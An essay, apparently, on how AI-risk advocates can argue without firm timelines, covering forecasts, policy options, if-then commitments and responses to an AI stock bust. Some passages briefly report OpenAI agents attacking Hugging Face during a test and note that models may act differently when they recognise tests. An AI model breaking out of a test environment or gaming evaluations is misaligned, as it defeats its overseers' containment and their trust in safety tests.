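A warning that names no year can't miss its date. If the argument for worrying about AI works without dates, advocates could avoid much of the trouble that Kokotajlo and other forecasters have had. The argument usually has five premises:

1. AI far more capable than people is possible.
2. Someone will probably build it.
3. Nobody knows how to control it reliably.
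4. Losing control of it could be catastrophic.
5. Acting now would reduce the danger.

The claim that acting now would help depends heavily on when such AI arrives, but the other premises depend on dates much less. Whether a machine can think better than people depends on what is physically possible, which won't change by 2060. If such a machine would be enormously valuable, companies and governments will have a reason to build it in any decade. A system that could defeat every human attempt to stop it would be about as dangerous in 2050 as in 2030.

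Dates matter somewhat for the premise about control, because researchers might solve the control problem before anyone builds superhuman AI. Suppose they have a 30% chance of solving it by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050 (both figures are invented). Delaying superhuman AI from 2030 to 2050 then lowers the chance that it arrives with the problem unsolved from 70% to 40%. That is a big improvement, but more than half of the risk remains. The 60% figure also assumes that people work on the problem during those twenty years, which they are less likely to do if everyone tells them there is no hurry.

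A bust could therefore change someone's view of when to act without giving them any reason to think superhuman AI would be safe. To reject the case for concern altogether, they would need a different objection, for example, that people can control very capable machines by ordinary means.

### Thirty years' notice

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known argument that a distant danger deserves attention now. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30–50 years and get an out-of-office reply, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts. Nobody would really treat thirty years' notice as a reason to do nothing, because nobody would know how long preparations might take.

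The comparison to an alien arrival makes the danger look more certain than it is. An email from aliens would be good evidence that they were coming, whereas people still disagree about whether superhuman AI will ever exist. The comparison also makes the danger look harder to avoid than it is. Humanity could do little about a superior fleet already on its way, but people are building the AI themselves and could build it differently.

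Russell does not seem to think that AGI is close. In February 2026 he said it was still several major breakthroughs away, according to *Stuart Russell* (Stellar Moments, 2026), a summary of a podcast episode. Less than a week later, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the race between AI companies could lead to human extinction.

Russell also expects a bust. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put the chance of one at 75% and called the evidence for AI's usefulness "pretty mixed", even in routine programming. He hoped that a bust would bring "a decade of respite" in which researchers could redirect the technology towards safe systems, but he expected someone to develop AGI eventually. A bust would confirm one of his predictions, so it would be strange to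 treat it as evidence against his warnings.

Many forecasters also now expect advanced AI in less than thirty years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that "short timelines" used to mean ten or twenty years. In 2016, one writer spent 8,500 words defending the then-bold claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. People with long timelines saw no sign of such AI arriving within thirty years, so they thought it made more sense to work on problems like surveillance and biased software. By 2025, according to Toner, forecasts from company leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years. She concludes that immediate investment in safety is needed even if the cautious forecasts are right.

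Some of Toner's readers thought she had described only the people she knew. One had recently heard a room of computational physicists laugh at the idea that AI might soon replace them. Another cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would achieve AGI. These are fair objections to the claim that almost everyone now expects advanced AI within twenty years. But the survey question was about current approaches, and a researcher who thinks those will fail might still expect a better approach within fifteen years.

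### Planning for many dates at once

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He means AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

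Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with 2027, has a wide range. Ord worked out what Kokotajlo's forecast of the time implied for American presidents:

| Presidential term | Chance that AI matches top experts in that term |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Any later one | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely presidential term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord imagines explaining the forecast to a clever policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this reply summarizes the forecast much better than "4 years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

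He warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date they find most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until experts agree. They may not agree until the AI has arrived, when only crude responses will be left.

Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early dates, but he worries that the safety community may be betting on them. It can take many years to found a research field, train students or rise to a senior job in government. He hesitated to write another book because he thought a book needs about five years to have much influence. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. Tsvi, a writer who works on reducing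 existential risk, complains in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that the field overemphasises plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

Some good ideas also take a long time to find. In the podcast *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and each needed to show the other that it had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.

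A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of the argument but thought that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because an early arrival would be more dangerous and a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for. The two sides disagree about how to divide the work, but both want plenty of it to start now.

Ord also considers what the world might look like if transformative AI arrives in 2035. By then, a bust may have eliminated today's leading AI companies, and people may have stopped listening to the safety community because so many years had passed without the changes it talked about. He therefore wants advocates to be less willing to say things that would make their position look discredited in such a world.

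### Reasons to talk about near dates anyway

The case for concern can be made without dates, but people who make it should still give the dates they believe. An adviser who thinks AI has an even chance of becoming uncontrollable within five years shouldn't tell a minister only that it might be dangerous some day. The minister would lack the estimate she most needed, and might be angry to learn later that her adviser had withheld it. Advisers can give the whole range of dates they consider plausible, as Ord does.

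Near dates also create urgency, and governments tend to neglect dangers that have no date. Many people have argued, for instance, that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. But urgency doesn't have to come from a forecast. In the New York Times article *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and Ben Buchanan complained that Washington lacked urgency and argued that AI was already powerful enough to threaten national security. They had worked on AI policy under presidents of different parties. The White House's change of mind that spring supports their approach, because officials were reacting to what Anthropic's Mythos could already do. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, by contrast, reading about nearer dates did little to change people's policy views.

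Short timelines matter most to people who want AI development to pause immediately, though the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* disputes this. It argues that a pause makes sense in a wide range of scenarios, because the case for one doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become.

This argument has some merit. If progress resumed at its old speed afterwards, a five-year pause from 2027 would delay dangerous AI by about five years whether it had been due in 2029 or 2045. But if it had been due in 2045, people would lose five years of better medicines and software long before the danger was close. Safety researchers would also spend the pause studying models that might have little in common with the dangerous ones. Pausing in 2040 would be better if people could tell the time had come and still had the power to stop. Someone who doubts this has a reason to support an early pause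 even on long timelines. But that case is harder to make to voters, and much harder if the pause has to last for decades.

### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed argument against drastic early rules. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish three things that people often confuse: better AI methods, useful products built on them, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory may improve its methods very quickly, but building products and getting people to adopt them takes much longer.

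Electric generators, for example, did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners got the full benefit only after redesigning their buildings and reorganising their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as one of its clues, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection.

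If change is this gradual, people will have time to find out which problems AI causes and write rules for them. Rules written too early may aim at the wrong things. A law that calls all AI in insurance "high-risk" could put the same burden on a program that reads scanned forms as on one that decides claims. The Future Society's 2023 computing threshold would also have aged badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think it would be very hard to enforce and would leave everyone relying on a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products. They also think nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to count, as insurers count car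 accidents. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number is acting on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

Slow adoption is only part of this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the premise about control, since they believe people can stay in charge of AI without any technical breakthrough. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. A forecast with nearer dates would not answer either point. They also don't oppose every AI law. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

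The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. He thought AI's unexpected abilities in areas such as hacking and biology could justify the government stopping companies from releasing some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI. A criminal can use AI against a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital takes fifteen years to use it well.

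Narayanan and Kapoor say the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. For years, programs that search software for flaws have been far better than people at parts of the job, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and eventually made software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes like this were rough, with teenagers able to bring down major websites. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. But they think restricting the best models would give defenders a few more months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind. They would rather spend money on better defences.

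They also recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a useful warning about rules that seem prudent, although encryption was never going to act by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is weakest on what happens inside AI companies. In 2025 they wrote that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while companies are developing it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that isolating the test properly was an ordinary remedy. That answer works as long as engineers can contain what they are testing, but the safety community doubts they could do so with systems much more capable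 than people.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, thinks they are probably close to right about the labour market in 2035 but that this isn't the important question. She asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Her question is rather vague, but it illustrates a general problem with their argument, which is that good evidence of slow change in offices and factories isn't good evidence about everything else AI might do.

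### A safeguard that takes ten years

A simple calculation shows how much dates matter to the claim that acting now would help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2045, with the probability spread evenly over the years between. Researchers want to develop a reliable way of checking what a model is aiming at, which will take them ten years. If they start in January 2027, they will finish at the end of 2036. The chance that AI arrives first is

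10% + 40% × 6/15 = 26%

If they wait five years before starting, they will finish at the end of 2041, and the chance becomes

10% + 40% × 11/15 ≈ 39%

Waiting makes them 13 percentage points more likely to be too late. This result doesn't require believing that AI is coming soon, since in these figures the chance of it arriving by 2030 is 10%.

The same calculation works for other views:

| | Arrives by 2030 | Arrives by 2045 | Too late if work starts in 2027 | Too late if work starts in 2032 | Cost of waiting |
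|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a bust | 10% | 50% | 26% | 39% | 13 points |
| After a bust | 5% | 40% | 19% | 31% | 12 points |
| Very short timelines | 80% | 95% | 86% | 91% | 5 points |

Someone who halved their estimate for 2030 because of a bust would still have almost as much reason to start the work immediately. Waiting five years makes a difference only if AI arrives between 2037 and 2041, and the bust has barely changed the probability of that. People with very short timelines have less reason to start and more reason to look for something faster, because AI will probably arrive before the work is finished even if they start now.

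Narayanan and Kapoor's point about wrong targets could weaken this case. Researchers who start in 2027 may design their safeguard for a kind of AI that nobody uses in 2040. But if they discover this in 2032, they can start again and finish no later than if they had waited. They will have lost five years' funding, a modest loss if the danger is real. A badly aimed law is worse than a badly aimed research project, because companies have to obey it until legislators repeal it, which they may be slow to do.

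### Policies for early and late arrival

Some policies would be useful on almost any timeline, while others are a bet on one:

| Policy | If transformative AI arrives by 2030 | If it arrives around 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report AI incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | Officials learn about dangerous models while they can still act | Officials build up two decades of evidence |
| Technical experts in government | Helps if the government hires them soon | Helps more, as the experts gain experience |
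| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Partly finished, but useful | Useful even if the attackers don't use AI |
| A ten-year research programme on control | Mostly too late | Possibly the most valuable item here |
| An immediate pause | Buys time when people most need it | Gives up years of benefits, probably too early |
| Detailed rules for today's kinds of model | Fit the dangerous systems fairly well | Probably out of date |

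Narayanan and Kapoor favour several policies that suit both dates. Their "no regret" measures include transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, more expertise in government, early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on these.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many different futures. The paper assumes a real possibility that transformative AI arrives within ten years, so its argument depends partly on timelines, but Ord, whose median is 2038, could easily accept that assumption. *Radical Optionality* also warns that deep uncertainty makes delay tempting and that delay has its own risks.

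In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that both camps supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government had taken no concrete action on them. They blame the government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking. If they are right, disagreement about timelines is not the main obstacle to these measures, and a bust that lengthened everyone's timelines might not make them much harder to pass.

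The measures that make sense on any timeline are mostly mild. None of them would stop a company from training a system that it couldn't control. Someone who thinks such a system could appear within three years would be right, given that belief, to find them hopelessly inadequate. So an argument without dates can support preparation quite well, but it is weaker support for a ban.

### Rules that wait for a capability

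If-then commitments are promises or rules that take effect when AI reaches a stated capability. They are meant to let people adopt strict rules without agreeing on when that will happen. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until protections against misuse and theft are in place. Such a commitment needs to specify the capability, a test that detects it, the required safeguards, and what to do if they aren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

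People who disagree about timelines can support the same if-then rule. Someone who expects the capability next year will think the rule is urgent, and someone who expects it in 2050 will think the rule imposes almost no burden until then. If a bust slowed AI down, the rule would take effect later, and no one would have to withdraw a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something looser when they tell policymakers to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently. An if-then rule would specify in advance which capability should make policymakers change course.

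However, these commitments have several weaknesses:

- **The threshold may be blurred.** Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. From the valley, hikers can see exactly where it is, but once they are climbing through thickening mist they can't say when they entered it. A capability that seems well defined years in advance may be just as hard to recognise up close. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had done so.
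- **Tests can miss an ability.** Testers may not find the best way to use a model, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.
- **Companies can change their own promises.** In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law would be harder to escape, but Congress would have to pass it first.
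- **The warning may come too late.** If a model crosses the threshold two years before AI becomes uncontrollable, a safeguard that takes ten years will be eight years late.

If-then commitments can't avoid the question of timelines completely, because warnings can come late. They work only if there is enough time between the capability and the catastrophe to do what the rule requires. A company can add security guards or withdraw a product fairly quickly, so a late trigger may be good enough for those measures. Research on controlling superhuman AI has to start before any trigger, so again someone has to pay for it while the danger is uncertain.

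### Incidents as evidence

Advocates can also point to things that AI has already done, such as the Hugging Face attack. That evidence doesn't depend on forecasts or share prices. Such incidents show that engineers can lose control of what their models do in particular cases, which makes the premise about control less theoretical. They are also easier for a busy official to understand than a probability distribution.

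Such incidents are still much weaker evidence about extinction than about security. Someone like Narayanan could respond to one by calling for better defences and stricter testing without changing his view of superintelligence.

People also have to hear about the incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack and that the European duty to report them also has important limits. It cites two further examples of the danger of underreporting, an incident in May 2026 at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. Both came to light later. If companies don't report such events, officials may wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign of safety. Researchers will also find it hard to tell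 whether incidents are becoming more common or journalists are getting better at finding them.

An argument based on incidents can also lose force because companies get better at preventing them. If companies learn to isolate their tests, there may be fewer break-ins in 2028 than in 2026, even though the models are more capable. Officials who supported AI rules because of the break-ins might then conclude that the problem had gone away. To prevent this, advocates would need to explain beforehand that keeping today's models inside a test is much easier than controlling a system that is better than its makers at finding ways out.

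## What advocates have been advised to do before and after a bust

Todd's main advice about a bust was also to explain things beforehand. In 2024 he wasn't sure that advocates could do much to prepare, but he thought it would help to have said publicly that AI shares might crash. He also wanted to be more careful about hyping what AI would do in the short term, because such hype makes the case for AI safety sound as if it depends on short-term progress. He thought safety organisations needed a plan for losing funding, and campaigners needed to think about what they would do if public opinion suddenly turned.

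About half of Todd's own share investments were in AI companies, and he thought it quite plausible that AI software would earn more than $1 trillion a year by 2030, so he wasn't asking anyone to be pessimistic about AI.

His advice is easy to follow, but it assumes that officials will remember the caveat. An adviser who mentions a possible crash once, then spends two years quoting investment figures, will probably still lose credibility if the crash comes. Advocates could also be too careful about making short-term claims. If a model is about to become good at attacking hospitals, officials need to hear about it.

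### Silence or an explanation

By August 2025 Leicht thought it was too late to hedge. He expected that anyone who started stressing the qualifications in well-known forecasts would only help the sceptics, who would cite this as a sign that collapse was near. He didn't think most people should bother to put their doubts on record.

He advised people whose standing had depended on very optimistic claims about AI progress and investment to deliberately "do nothing" after a bust. He said they should "go into hiding a little bit" and come back when officials wanted to talk about AI again, because until then every public appearance would remind people of their earlier claims.

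This assumes that interest in AI will return without them and that officials will be more forgiving by then. But Leicht says officials keep old memos, so an adviser who disappears in 2027 and returns in 2029 will face those memos without having explained them.

Officials may also take silence after a bust as an admission. In a made-up example, 100 people advise Congress on AI, of whom 50 were careful about what they claimed and 50 oversold it. After a bust, 40 of the careful advisers explain themselves, because they have a good explanation, but only 10 of the others do. Of the 50 who stay silent, 40 oversold AI, so an official who knows nothing else about a silent adviser should think there's an 80% chance that he oversold it. If all 100 kept quiet, an official could learn nothing from their silence, but each careful adviser has a reason to speak up.

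During the November 2026 fall, Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NHPR that AI could be "out of favor" through the following year. An adviser who hid for that long would also miss most of the opportunity for a serious AI law that Leicht himself expected before the presidential primaries, while opponents of regulation would have no reason to hide.

Zvi took nearly the opposite approach in *AI #194* on 12 November 2026, when many people were moving their forecasts earlier. He told readers to prepare for the world to go crazy in 2027, but also for 2029 to arrive with things looking mostly normal. He warned that if 2027 passed quietly, critics would call everyone who had been worried "discredited" and use this to dismiss AI safety forever.

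Zvi accepted that the forecasters should lose some credibility in that case. He compared it to what the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, when some others gave him 1%. Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should have lowered their trust in Silver's after a Clinton win, but only from 50% to

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.99) ≈ 42%

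Zvi was writing about missed dates, but the same approach would work for a crash in share prices. However, it only suits people who gave probabilities. Someone who told a senator flatly that AGI would arrive in 2027 can't use Silver's defence, and would do better to admit the mistake.

Leicht is probably right that advocates are the wrong people to lead the argument after a bust. After the worst week in November, Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, wrote that the fall reflected investors' judgment of how AI is financed more than their judgment of AI itself. He noted that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The same argument would have sounded more like an excuse coming from an advocate.

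Leicht mainly objects to repeating the explanation in public. Advocates could meet that objection by explaining once what they had said and where they were wrong, answering officials who ask, and otherwise talking about something else. This would avoid most of the damage from silence. Both this approach and Leicht's advice rest on guesses about how officials would react.

### Paying for somebody else's movement

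Remmelt Ellen doubted that better messaging would be enough. He saw a crash as an opportunity for regulation but thought the safety community was badly placed to use it. He therefore wanted donors to fund a movement outside that community, and to start before the crash.

One reader, Seth Herd, complained that Ellen's post didn't say how anyone would do this. Ellen replied that experienced organisers were still working on a plan and that he didn't want to rush it. He had once hurriedly edited a press release for the protest group Stop AI, and it backfired because he hadn't dealt with obvious concerns.

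In a follow-up that month, he considered what to do if a crash came before such a movement was ready. He suggested giving money to groups that already opposed AI companies, so that their staff could work full-time. He wanted donors to support groups with very different politics, which might stop AI from dividing left and right as climate change had. He also wanted the money to come without conditions, since many of these groups distrust people who take money from technology billionaires. He said a fund had cancelled a grant promised to one organisation, which then wanted nothing more to do with the safety community.

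The biggest risk in Ellen's plan is that the money comes without conditions. A donor who is mainly worried about extinction might pay for a campaign that wins a law on deepfakes and then stops. But if the donor insists on rules for dangerous models, the campaigners may decide their suspicions were right. Ellen's plan works best with groups that already want something useful for both purposes, such as limits on computing power.

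The timing of a crash is also hard to predict. Ellen wrote in April 2025, and none of the falls in AI shares had become a bust by early December 2026. The shares fell steeply in November 2026 but partly recovered within weeks. A group that hired staff in 2025 for a crash would have needed another purpose in the meantime.

Knight Lee, who had doubted that a bust would cause much outrage, liked the idea of an alliance but thought advocates should also keep working with AI companies and lobbying the government. He argued that even if the companies went bankrupt, their researchers would move elsewhere and still have influence. Ellen didn't want to work with OpenAI or Anthropic, which he thought had betrayed people who were worried about extinction. Donors can fund both kinds of work without settling this argument, although some outside groups may refuse money from anyone who also works with the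 companies.

### Using a bust to think again

All of this advice assumes that the advocates are basically right. In December 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that they might not be, in a post meant to be read when the bubble burst. Many people in the safety community belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

The writer recalled how the movement had questioned itself after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its biggest donors. An AI bust should lead to even deeper reflection, the writer argued, because most members had nothing to do with FTX but many had helped to spread the belief that AGI was close. The post warned against two ways of avoiding the lesson:

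- **Reinterpreting the prediction.** The futurist Ray Kurzweil has often found ways to count his failed predictions as essentially correct. An advocate might similarly claim that AI would have arrived on time if companies hadn't held it back for safety reasons.
- **Moving the date.** Elon Musk said year after year that Tesla's cars were about a year away from driving themselves.

This warning is worth taking seriously, but the first excuse could turn out to be true if companies or governments do slow AI down. Anyone who offered it would need to show that the slowdown happened and caused the delay.

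The post is less convincing about what a bust would prove. It argued that investors were betting only on ordinary improvements to office software, shopping and customer service, not on AGI, and that if AI couldn't deliver even those, AGI must be a long way off. That would be a good argument after a bust in which businesses tried AI and found it useless, but not after one caused by interest rates. The post also said AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses, which looks much less plausible after AI companies' revenue growth in 2026.

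One reader replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within a decade would justify the movement's work on it. Another said this depended on what else the money could fund, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, and on whether the work helped. If AI wasn't about to become dangerous, a successful campaign for a pause could delay useful medical research for no benefit. So a proper re-examination would cover the policies as well as the predicted dates.

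Advocates could write down now, before any bust, what would change their minds, such as a year in which Epoch's index hardly rose while companies were still spending heavily. This would make it harder for them to invent an excuse afterwards, and harder for critics to treat any fall in share prices as the test of their warnings.

### Should people who fear AI own AI shares?

According to *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect an AI catastrophe to prove they mean it by shorting the market, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. But nobody could collect on this bet if the catastrophe killed everyone, and it would lose money for as long as AI made companies richer. The opposing advice is to buy AI shares.

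Some donors already mission hedge. Suppose a donor has $100 million, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If she buys AI shares, she will have $180 million if progress is fast and $20 million if it's slow. If she holds cash, she will have $100 million either way. Her average wealth is the same, so the better choice depends on whether a dollar does more good when progress is fast or when it's slow. In the table, each $1 million does one unit of good, or two in the scenario where money is more useful.

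| | Money does twice as much good if progress is fast | Money does twice as much good if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 190 | 110 |
| Cash | 150 | 150 |

The usual argument for hedging is that money is most useful when AI is advancing quickly. But one of Todd's readers pointed out that a real pessimist might think the opposite. If humanity has almost no chance unless AI slows down, donors should want to be rich after a crash, when their money could still make a difference. That is a reason to own assets that rise when AI shares fall. Hedging with AI shares also helps only if their prices follow AI progress. If the two were unrelated, the shares would score 150, the same as cash, with more risk.

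Todd's critics cared less about returns than about the conflict of interest. The reader who wanted donors to sell their shares compared such donors to climate campaigners who invest in oil. Another reader suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, so that the donor couldn't get rich from them. The first reader answered that this wouldn't remove the bias, because people also like the idea of giving away a billion dollars.

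The conflict could extend to organisations. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that employees who grew rich at AI companies now fund some of the groups that evaluate and oversee those companies. Even without being corrupt, such a group might hesitate to publish a report that could halve its donors' wealth.

The safety community relied on a technology fortune long before Anthropic's share offering. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to give away his Facebook fortune. One estimate on LessWrong puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, about $1.2 billion of it through Coefficient Giving. The organization now invites other donors to join its funds, which could make it depend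 less on one couple but more on Anthropic's employees.

No choice about investing in AI companies would look good to everyone after a crash. Advocates who kept their shares would look foolish, though at least they would have lost money along with everyone else. Those who sold just before the crash might look as if they had known it was coming. Short sellers would look worst, because warnings can push prices down and people would suspect them of frightening investors on purpose. Advocates who never owned any shares would have the least to explain.

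Owning AI shares makes an advocate's warnings look suspect even while prices are high. When Anthropic went public, The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* quoted Amodei's 2024 remark that it's bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for promoting what you own. The writer thought Amodei was surely doing that now, but conceded that his warnings had tended to do the opposite.

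Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his shares, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The pledge answers the charge that he stands to get rich, but whoever receives the shares will have the same conflict of interest until they sell them.

Donors can at least separate the hedge from the money that charities need for wages. *Most donors get risk wrong* criticises people who keep their wealth in a single AI company but give only to the most rigorously tested charities, taking huge risks with their money and almost none with their giving. It notes that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. A donor who has promised a charity three years of funding could sell enough shares now to pay for it, and hedge with the rest. This wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, but the charity's staff would no longer lose their jobs in a crash.

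### Advice since the November fall

Some prominent advocates carried on much as before. In *AI #196*, published on 26 November, Zvi gave the market's fall one sentence, mainly about Trump stepping in to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia. The newsletter still had a section called "Quickly, There's No Time". Zvi had said before the fall that he might be wrong about 2027, and lower share prices did not require him to say more.

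Around the start of December, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, offered advice on using the election result. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, the charity Todd co-founded. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from the other party to override a veto. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already like:

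- making companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government
- tightening controls on chip exports and stopping smugglers
- possibly, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress, and requiring "kill switches"

He also suggests using bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

Most of these measures would survive a bust fairly well. A senator who thinks AI is overpriced can still object to China stealing the technology. But Wiblin also says that the next two years may be the most important ever for AI, and he expects support for stronger rules to keep growing as concern about AI rises. A bust could reverse that growth, and critics would quote his statement about the next two years if they turned out to be uneventful.

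The most direct advice about how to use the fall in share prices came from outside the safety community. In *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech*, Bertoldi and Buti calculated that companies in the Nasdaq index lost $8.7 trillion in value between 6 October and 20 November. They argue that American technology companies now need European customers more than Europe needs their products, so the EU should resist any pressure to loosen its regulations or weaken its competition policy.

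Like Ellen's plan, this one would take advantage of the companies' weakness. But it is less demanding, because defending an existing law is easier than passing a new one, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI is dangerous. The main risk is that the opportunity won't last. Bertoldi and Buti expected the American economy to slow sharply and possibly drag Europe down, and European governments in a recession might be tempted to loosen the rules themselves.
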